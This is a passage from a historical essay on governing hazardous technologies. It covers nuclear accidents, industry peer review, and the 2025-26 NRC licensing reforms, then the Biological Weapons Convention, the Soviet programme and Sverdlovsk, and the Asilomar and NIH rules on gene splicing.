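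The containment held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped, and health studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. About 144,000 people had left the area, partly because the NRC's chairman feared for several days that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, although there was too little oxygen for it to do so.

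A nearly identical accident had begun in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. Their reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned in early 1978 that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company had not sent them out by March 1979. Even without this warning, the NRC had reason to look at such accidents. As Lewis and colleagues had complained in September 1978, the 1975 study identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, but the agency's research and rules still concentrated on other things, above all the sudden break of a large pipe.

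The NRC then required better training and examinations for operators, ordered reviews of control rooms, stationed at least two of its inspectors at every site, and set up an office to study malfunctions across the industry. It also required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a plant.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had switched off safety systems and let the reactor's power fall too low. To raise it again, they had pulled out nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons. In this design, the reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. The control rods also had graphite tips, so inserting them all at once briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the power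 surged and the reactor exploded. The reactor had no Western-style containment building.

Soviet engineers knew about both flaws. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had damaged the fuel in a reactor of the same design, and tests at a new plant in Lithuania in 1983 had shown the effect of the rods. The design institute told other plants that it intended to correct the problem, but nobody had done so by 1986, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous the shutdown button could be. Secrecy kept people at one site from learning from near misses at another, as Sagan found it did in the American nuclear forces.

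Over the next few years, Soviet engineers redesigned the control rods and changed the fuel in the remaining reactors of this type. Other countries first complained that Moscow had said nothing about the accident until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By September 1986, governments had agreed on a convention requiring countries to report such accidents promptly.

### Fukushima

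The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The three running reactors shut down, and diesel generators started up to keep them cool. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which stood 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled most of the generators, many of them in basements, along with switchgear and batteries. Over the next three days, all three cores melted and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and saved the plant's two newest reactors.

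In 2008, engineers at the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The plant was prepared for about 6. Managers doubted the forecast and asked a committee of civil engineers to study it further. TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence. One died in 2024, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of the other two in 2025, agreeing that the forecast had not been reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant. That may be the right standard for a criminal conviction, but it seems much too high for deciding whether to move some generators uphill, which would have been cheap.

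Verma and Williams (2025) point out in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* that engineers had settled the height of the seawall, the position of the generators and the design of the containment before construction began in the 1960s. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, although the generators, at least, were still easy to move in 2008.

Japan's regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement the United States had abandoned in 1974. Japan replaced the regulator with an independent authority, which wrote much stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power. The NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that crews can connect when all the installed equipment has failed. The portable equipment deals directly with common-cause failure because nobody has to predict which disaster will occur.

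| Accident | Warning | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Stuck valve in Ohio, 1977 | Industry inspection body, December 1979 | 9 months |
| | | Evacuation-planning rule, August 1980 | 17 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Rod tests, 1983 | Convention on early notification, September 1986 | 5 months |
| | | World association of operators, May 1989 | 3 years |
| | | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | 8 years |
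| Fukushima, March 2011 | TEPCO's tsunami estimate, 2008 | NRC orders on portable equipment, March 2012 | 1 year |
| | | New Japanese regulator, September 2012 | 18 months |
| | | New Japanese standards, July 2013 | 28 months |

National regulators and companies mostly acted within about two years, while substantive international rules took much longer. In all three cases, someone inside the industry had described the crucial problem one to three years beforehand, so better prediction would have added little. The warnings needed to reach someone with the authority and motive to spend money acting on them.

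### Companies that inspect one another

In December 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta, after seeing one company's mistake threaten the whole industry. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* for that reason.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of the team's members are engineers on loan from other utilities, so they know what a well-run control room looks like and can take ideas back to their own plants. The team spends around two weeks watching crews work, following maintenance jobs and interviewing staff. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

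The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine anyone or close a plant, but its plant ratings put pressure on utilities in two ways. The utilities' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a plant with a poor rating costs more to insure. INPO also gathers the chief executives in private once a year and shows them how every plant scored. Rees found that the embarrassment of a poor score mattered a great deal to executives who were used to being respected.

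If shame fails, INPO can go to a company's board or rely on the NRC. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much result. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees took this as evidence that self-regulation worked because a government regulator with real powers backed it.

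American plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one in 1990. The NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Both INPO's reviewers and the NRC's resident inspectors also missed serious damage that developed over years at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the stuck valve in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. INPO keeps its ratings and reports confidential, which encourages staff to be candid but leaves outsiders unable to judge its work.

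Operators copied the model in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It also conducts peer reviews but has much less leverage. Many of its members are state companies that no insurer or rival executive can embarrass, and no world regulator can step in when a member ignores advice. Before Fukushima, reviews were infrequent and some operators received few. Members have since agreed to a review at least every four years.

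Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which entered into force in 1996, each government writes a report on its own plants every three years, and the others read it and ask questions. The treaty sets out general principles but no technical standards, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required countries to upgrade old plants to limit long-term contamination. The United States, Russia and others resisted, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The IAEA needs an invitation to check whether a reactor is safe, although it can demand access to the reactor's fuel to check for theft.

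### Deaths from the fuels that replaced nuclear power

Strict rules and public fear also cause harm, including deaths. When a country closes its reactors or doesn't build them, it usually burns more coal or gas, and the air pollution causes deaths that get little public attention.

In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, two climate scientists then at NASA, made the best-known estimate of the deaths nuclear power has prevented and caused. They took all the nuclear electricity generated from 1971 to 2009, assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have supplied it, and multiplied by published death rates per unit of electricity. They concluded that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution and caused about 4,900. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, since the death rates came from European studies and some countries might have built dams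 or used less power instead. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred for nuclear power to have caused more deaths than it prevented.

Germany offers a more direct test, because it closed about half its nuclear capacity within months of Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to train a statistical model of how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper put the extra deaths from air pollution at about 1,100 a year. The version published in 2022 gives a total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths. They argue that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think the closures were worthwhile.

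After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its reactors and imported fuel instead, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. A 2019 working paper by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people heated their homes less because of the higher prices, and that this led to at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. The estimate covers 21 large cities with about 28% of the population. The government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, that of a worker with lung cancer. Fukushima prefecture counts more than 2,000 deaths from the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them among frail patients whom rescuers moved in a hurry.

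The largest estimates come from a 2024 working paper by Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang. They compared the growth of nuclear power before and after Chernobyl, estimated how much each missing plant added to air pollution, and converted the pollution into years of life lost. The total was about 318 million life-years worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. The American figure is hard to attribute to Chernobyl alone. Walker and Wellock note that American utilities had ordered no new plants since 1978, eight years before the accident. Demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive, which would have hurt nuclear power even without the accident.

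These studies make a strong case against closing working reactors in a panic. They provide much less evidence about safety rules, because none of them measures what a particular rule cost or prevented. The German reactors met the rules in force when the government closed them. A country that had skipped the precautions might have had another large accident, lost public support for nuclear power sooner and burned even more coal.

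### Whether regulation made reactors expensive

Safety rules could still have caused deaths indirectly by making new plants unaffordable. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that ever-stricter safety requirements had roughly quadrupled the cost of an American plant, after adjusting for inflation. Builders had to tear out finished work to meet new rules while interest accumulated on their loans.

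In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes by breaking down five decades of American construction costs item by item. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent projects, workers installed materials up to 13 times more slowly than the rates the industry used for planning. Later plants of a given design also cost more than the first, the opposite of what happens with most manufactured goods.

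This weakens Cohen's claim but doesn't refute it. Some supervision exists because regulators require records for every weld, so a soft cost can also be a regulatory one. But regulators can't be responsible for the whole cost when crews wait for parts or engineers finish the drawings after construction has started. South Korea lowered its costs for decades by building the same few designs repeatedly. Plants probably cost less to build under strict, stable rules than under moderate rules that keep changing.

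### The American licensing reforms

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite nearly all its regulations. The NRC had nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until late November 2026, to make them final, according to its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order also set deadlines of 18 months for licensing a new reactor and 12 months for licensing an old one to keep running. Power Magazine reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called the effort "the most comprehensive redesign of our regulatory system in nearly 50 years". The pressure for it came from rising demand for electricity and the small number of plants built since the 1970s, rather than from an accident.

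The changes have come quickly:

- In November 2025 the NRC repealed some of its procedural rules with immediate effect, on the ground that they duplicated or conflicted with the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025).
- In December it proposed expiry dates for several regulations that it considered obsolete. One of them deals with the risk of an aircraft hitting a reactor, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* points out.
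- In March 2026 it published Part 53, a new licensing route for any type of reactor.
- In April it shortened environmental reviews and, in the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), loosened the hearings that it must hold before licensing a plant. Mandatory hearings go back to Anderson's reforms of 1957.

Part 53 is the easiest of these to defend. The NRC explains that its older rules assumed water-cooled reactors, so anyone with a different design had to keep applying for exemptions. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* supports the change and notes that the previous process had produced only two operating reactors in nearly 40 years. Licensing explains only part of that record. The two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were licensed in 2012 but took more than a decade to build, and their supplier went bankrupt during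 construction.

Critics worry most about the NRC's independence. Trump dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and the White House now reviews the agency's rules before they are issued. Former NRC officials have warned that staff facing fixed deadlines and political pressure will find it harder to say that a design isn't ready. In January 2025, under a 2024 law, the NRC revised its mission statement to recognise its role in "enabling" nuclear technology. That role is milder than the AEC's old duty to promote the industry, but Walker and Wellock, writing for the NRC, concluded that promotion and protection had proved incompatible within one agency.

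Another dispute concerns radiation limits. Regulators assume that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer, and they require plants to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable. The order required the NRC to reconsider both the assumption and the requirement. Supporters of a change say that companies spend heavily to prevent harm that nobody has clearly demonstrated at very low doses. Opponents reply that a real effect would be too small to detect, and that the main scientific bodies still advise using the assumption.

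The NRC is also reducing its routine oversight, which Nieh justified by citing "high levels of industry safety performance", according to Nuclear Engineering International. A good record is some evidence that plants need less supervision, but effective supervision would produce the same record. And meltdowns are so rare that a good record is little evidence of how likely they are.

Much of the new approach replaces fixed requirements with probabilistic risk assessment. This can direct attention to the failures that matter most, as the 1975 study did with small leaks. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, has objected that plant risk assessments assume far fewer worker mistakes than occur at real plants. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC not to treat calculated probabilities as absolute measures of risk without adequate data. Water-cooled reactors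 now have thousands of reactor-years of data, but many of the designs that Part 53 is meant to help have none.

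## 1969–2001: A ban on biological weapons and the first rules for gene splicing

Governments and scientists each made an early attempt to control biology before the disasters they feared had happened. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons. Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War, but nobody had used the far more powerful weapons that American and Soviet laboratories developed afterwards. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, which had not yet harmed anyone.

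### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make. The United States had worked on these weapons since 1943, and its tests over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that a single aircraft could expose people across thousands of square kilometres.

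The events that led to this decision mostly involved chemicals. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an Army test range in Utah, apparently from drifting nerve agent, and critics of the Vietnam War were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides there. Nixon ordered a review of both chemical and biological weapons. Officials concluded that germs were slow and unpredictable weapons and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, added that germs could give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale. The United States therefore had more to gain than most countries by discouraging everyone from acquiring biological weapons.

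Renunciation was much easier than giving up the bomb would have been in 1946, because Nixon's own generals hardly expected to use biological weapons.

### A ban without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, leaving the harder problem of chemical weapons for later. Until March 1971, the Soviet Union objected to separating the two. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

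The treaty's members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs that could go out of date, so it covers even organisms that nobody had created in 1972. But a laboratory can lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether it is breaking the treaty depends largely on its purpose, which is hard to observe.

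The convention has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts its reliance on members' promises and voluntary exchanges of information with the nuclear safeguards system. Britain's first draft would have let the United Nations investigate alleged attacks and would have banned research aimed at producing weapons, but negotiators dropped both provisions. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. No member made a formal complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The council voted down Russia's request for an investigation.

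American officials accepted a treaty they could not verify because they did not think they were giving up much. If another country cheated, the United States would still have its nuclear weapons.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that new genetic methods could produce better weapons. They set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people by the late 1980s. Biopreparat's scientists prepared smallpox and plague for use in weapons and tried to make bacteria that would resist antibiotics. Many of them believed that the United States was also violating the treaty.

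Western governments learned most of this from people who left. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992. In the same year, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the programme had continued and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to Russia's military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

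The treaty therefore failed to prevent or detect the largest known biological weapons programme, but it gave American and British officials a clear rule to cite when they privately pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme.

### How investigators explained Sverdlovsk

The Soviet programme also had a serious accident. In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected a military laboratory in the city, but when the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, the Soviet government again blamed meat. Soviet doctors presented their evidence in the United States in 1988, and several scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible.

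In 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, said that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team there that summer to check. The most important evidence came from three sources:

- Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples hidden from the security services. The samples showed bleeding around the lymph nodes in the chest, which is typical of inhaled anthrax. Infected meat usually damages the gut first.
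- The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to find out where each victim had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the laboratory.
- Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

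Contaminated meat would not have caused a pattern of cases that followed the wind. In 1994 the team reported at least 66 deaths and estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

An accident that killed dozens of people in a large city should have been a strong warning, but other governments could hardly have learned much from it when they couldn't establish that it had happened. An admission came after thirteen years and a convincing account after fifteen, and both depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union.

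### Why talks on verification collapsed in 2001

The revelations about biological weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq encouraged the treaty's members to begin negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept some visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

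On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amount of rewording would fix it. Its negotiators had three main objections:

- The protocol would not catch a determined cheater, who could work at one of the thousands of sites that nobody had to declare. Even at a declared site, visitors would find ordinary equipment with both lawful and unlawful uses.
- Visitors could learn the trade secrets of American drug companies and the weak points in the country's defences against biological attack.
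- Some countries wanted to use the protocol to loosen controls on exports of biological equipment.

Detection was probably a harder problem to solve than the concern about commercial secrets, which Wasil and colleagues emphasise. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing kilograms of plutonium, but a government can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial, so an inventory of bacteria is much less informative.

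European governments and other supporters argued that the protocol would make cheating riskier and more expensive, though they did not claim it would provide certainty. A government would have to hide whole sites or lie about them, and a false declaration would itself be a violation. Supporters could also cite Iraq, where United Nations inspectors found in the mid-1990s that the country had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium that its hospitals could not have used. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents. Inspection can therefore work, but those inspectors had sweeping powers over a defeated country, and no government would grant such powers voluntarily.

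The American objections show that the protocol would have been weak, though stronger than no protocol. Even so, it might not have been an improvement, because visits that found nothing could have created false confidence. The United States had no alternative ready that other members would accept. In December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

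Members agreed in 2022 to create a working group on strengthening the convention, including its verification. The group missed its first target for finishing a report. It ended its December 2025 session without a final text and scheduled another session for February, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It did not finish in February either, although it made "modest progress" on the last day, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

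Delegates made more progress in August. By the end of that session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft, including nearly all of the passages on what future verification talks might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the agreed paragraphs count only if every member accepts the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records repeated objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions, and American questions about whether any verification arrangement should be legally binding. Delegates still disagree about export controls, which contributed to the protocol's failure in 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questioned whether the group had made enough progress to finish on time.

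At the start of December 2026 the group had only its final week left, which the United Nations' *Session Program* lists for 7–11 December. The draft would set up another working group to continue discussing verification, a body to advise members on new science and another to encourage cooperation. Even if the session succeeded, the treaty would still have no inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could collapse if members failed to agree.

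Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared fifty years ago, and CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. The treaty probably helped make the weapons disreputable. But Nixon's advisers had already thought them unattractive to armies, and other governments may have reached the same conclusion without a treaty.

### The moratorium on gene splicing

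While diplomats were finishing the BWC, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and spread tumour genes from person to person. Berg postponed the experiment.

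In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed an easy way to put foreign genes into bacteria, and many laboratories could soon do it. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines.

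Biologists seem to have complied, although no law required it. Szilard had far less success in 1939, when Joliot-Curie refused to delay publishing his work on fission. Berg's group asked for a greater sacrifice, because it wanted experiments stopped altogether. It helped that the group's members were leaders of the field, that no war was approaching, and that most of the American work depended on government grants.

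### Asilomar and the containment rules

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed sharply about the risks of gene splicing, and several disliked the idea of any rules. On the last evening, lawyers told them that a laboratory could be liable if its work made someone ill, which helped make them more willing to accept rules. The next morning, a majority agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

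The central idea was to match each kind of experiment to a level of containment, so scientists could resume work before they knew exactly how dangerous it was. In June 1976, 23 months after the Berg letter, NIH made this approach binding on the researchers it funded. Its guidelines combined two kinds of barrier.

Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good hygiene, to P4, a sealed building with airlocks, filtered air and closed cabinets. Biological containment meant using organisms that would die outside the laboratory. The basic level, EK1, used *E. coli* K-12, a strain that had lived in laboratories for decades and no longer did well in the gut. EK2 required a deliberately weakened version, in which no more than one cell in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA in tests imitating natural conditions. EK3 also required researchers to have confirmed the weakness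 in animals or people.

| DNA that researchers put into *E. coli* | Minimum containment in 1976 |
|---|---|
| From bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| From most plants | P2 and EK1 |
| From fish, frogs or reptiles | P2 and EK2 |
| From mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| From humans and other primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |
| Genes for the most dangerous toxins | Forbidden |

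These levels applied to experiments that copied unsorted pieces of DNA. The requirements were stricter for DNA from species closer to humans, mainly because that DNA was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. Researchers could use a lower level once they had purified a gene and shown that it was harmless.

For example, a San Francisco team looking for a way to make insulin wanted to copy the rat insulin gene, which required a P3 laboratory and an EK2 system. Early in 1977 the team used a carrier for the gene that NIH had approved in principle but not yet certified. When the researchers realised this, they destroyed the copies and repeated the work with a certified carrier. NIH had no inspectors to catch the mistake, and the story became public only months later.

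Work on the human insulin gene required stricter containment. No EK3 system was available, so Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard needed a P4 laboratory. In September 1978 the group flew to one at Porton Down, Britain's centre for defence against chemical and biological weapons. After weeks of awkward work in the sealed laboratory, the group found that rat DNA had contaminated its materials and that it had copied the rat gene again. The company Genentech succeeded first, using a human gene it had built from chemicals. The requirements for that were much lighter, because a manufactured gene contains no unknown human DNA.

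A simple calculation shows why the rules required both kinds of barrier. A millilitre of thick culture holds about a billion bacteria. If someone spills ten millilitres, roughly 100 cells might survive even at the EK2 standard. If the laboratory's filters and cabinets let one cell in 1,000 escape, then on average about one cell would both escape and survive for every ten spills.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the barriers fail independently. That assumption caused a lot of trouble in reactor risk assessment, but it was unusually reasonable here. A tired technician might leave a door open and forget to close a cabinet, but those mistakes wouldn't make the bacteria any better at surviving in the gut.

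### Testing the feared hazard

Scientists then investigated whether the danger was real. Volunteers swallowed K-12, and it disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA was extremely unlikely to make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that year that animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random human gene would rarely work inside a bacterium.

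Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin's team at NIH ran the most direct test. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours in them, into K-12. They worked in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, formerly the centre of the American biological weapons programme. Mice that ate or were injected with live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. Some preparations carrying two joined copies did infect mice when injected. The team reported in 1979 that the viral DNA, once inside bacteria, was many orders of magnitude less infectious than the virus itself.

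Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* that the few infections mattered because they showed that viral DNA could sometimes reach an animal by a new route. They were right that the experiments had not ruled out every hazard, but polyoma virus already infects mice very efficiently, so a much less efficient route added little danger. The experiments tested the original fear well but provided much less evidence about hosts other than K-12.

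NIH relaxed its guidelines in steps beginning in January 1979. By April 1982, it had replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case approval for a few categories of experiments, and most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest containment. NIH also considered making the rules voluntary but decided against it.

The historian Susan Wright argues that NIH relaxed its rules further than the evidence justified, because it loosened them for many organisms after testing mainly one. She also points out that a new industry, and biologists with stakes in it, pressed for the change. But several independent tests had contradicted the main fears, and keeping the 1976 rules would have meant ignoring the results.

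### Cambridge holds its own inquiry

The NIH guidelines did not end concern among people who lived near the laboratories. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its professors opposed the plan. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for the evening of 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. Vellucci said that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake."

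The city council halted P3 work and appointed a review board of residents from outside the field, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a man who sold heating oil. The board met twice a week that autumn, questioned scientists on both sides and held public debates. Early in 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some additions, including a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. In February the council passed an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, including those of private companies, which the NIH rules did not bind. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to close that gap nationally and passed none.

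Cambridge later became one of the world's largest biotechnology centres. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that the public process built the trust that made this possible, and that scientists' self-policing was only a small part of how the United States governed the technology. The inquiry did not drive the industry away, and it gave companies clear rules, but having Harvard and MIT in the city was surely a bigger attraction. People outside the field scrutinised the containment scheme for eight months and left it largely intact. The scientists at Asilomar had produced reasonable technical rules, but they had not persuaded Cambridge residents that scientists should decide alone.

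### Whether Asilomar deserves its reputation

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can govern dangerous research responsibly. AI researchers chose the same place for a 2017 meeting on principles for AI. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that the conference had let research proceed safely and had earned the public's trust by dealing openly with the risks. No one has traced an epidemic to this kind of gene splicing in the half-century since the conference.

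That safety record is weak evidence for the rules, because K-12 would probably not have caused an epidemic without them either. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, soon decided that the whole effort was a mistake. His criticism relies too much on hindsight. Nobody had tested the danger in 1974, and the precautions mostly meant a few years of delay and inconvenience for some laboratories. Asilomar deserves more credit for making rules that were easy to correct, as Collingridge would have wanted. Biologists began cautiously, ran experiments to measure the danger, and loosened the restrictions when they found little.

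The complaint about who made the decisions is stronger. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Journalists had attended, so the meeting wasn't secret, but the organisers chose the participants and the questions. They deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, partly because they had only a few days and wanted an agreement. The narrow agenda was probably necessary to finish in time, but it meant that participants considered only whether well-meaning scientists might cause an accident.

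Asilomar's more serious omission was weapons. Several Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a programme around the same methods. One of the programme's aims was to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which was close to the first type of experiment in the Berg letter. The BWC's ban did not stop this work, and a broader conference could not have either. But Asilomar is a limited precedent for controlling catastrophic technology, because it did not address deliberate attack, which is probably biology's worst case.

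About 300 people met at Asilomar again in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers invited senior biologists, ethicists, social scientists, security specialists and younger researchers, and they put weapons and artificial intelligence on the agenda. Participants published separate appeals on different subjects, which people could choose to sign, and did not try to agree on a single set of rules. The 2025 meeting answered many of the criticisms of the 1975 one, but it was less decisive. The first meeting had one technique to discuss and a funding agency waiting to turn its conclusions into rules. By 2025 the field included companies and laboratories all over the world that no single agency paid for.

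### NIH proposes to replace the guidelines

On 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace its 1976 guidelines, which it had amended many times. Whether the guidelines apply to an organism depends on how researchers made it. A harmless bacterium with one added gene can need a committee's approval, while a natural germ that causes a deadly disease falls outside the guidelines, although other rules may cover it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all laboratory biomedical research with biohazards that might endanger human health, including natural pathogens, toxins and genetically modified cells.

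The draft strengthens some controls and loosens others. In its comparison of the draft with the current rules, NIH (2026) describes these changes:

| | Current guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | Not covered unless researchers use altered or synthetic genetic material | Covered if they cause human disease |
| Modified plants | Covered | Dropped |
| Routine low-risk work | Full biosafety committee must review it if it needs approval | One member or a few can approve certain classes |
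| Lowering containment | NIH must approve every case | NIH must approve first requests for the more dangerous agents; local committees can approve others |
| Accident reports | Public can request those sent to NIH | Institutions must post all reports online |

Publishing accident reports could be the most useful change, because laboratories could learn from one another's near misses. It could also discourage staff from reporting them, as the nuclear industry feared when it decided to keep its peer reviews confidential. Giving local committees more authority would save time on routine work, but their members often work for the institution whose research they judge.

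NIH funding would still determine who has to comply. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research of this kind, whoever pays for it. A company with no NIH money would remain exempt, as in 1976. NIH asked for suggestions on how to encourage such laboratories to comply voluntarily.

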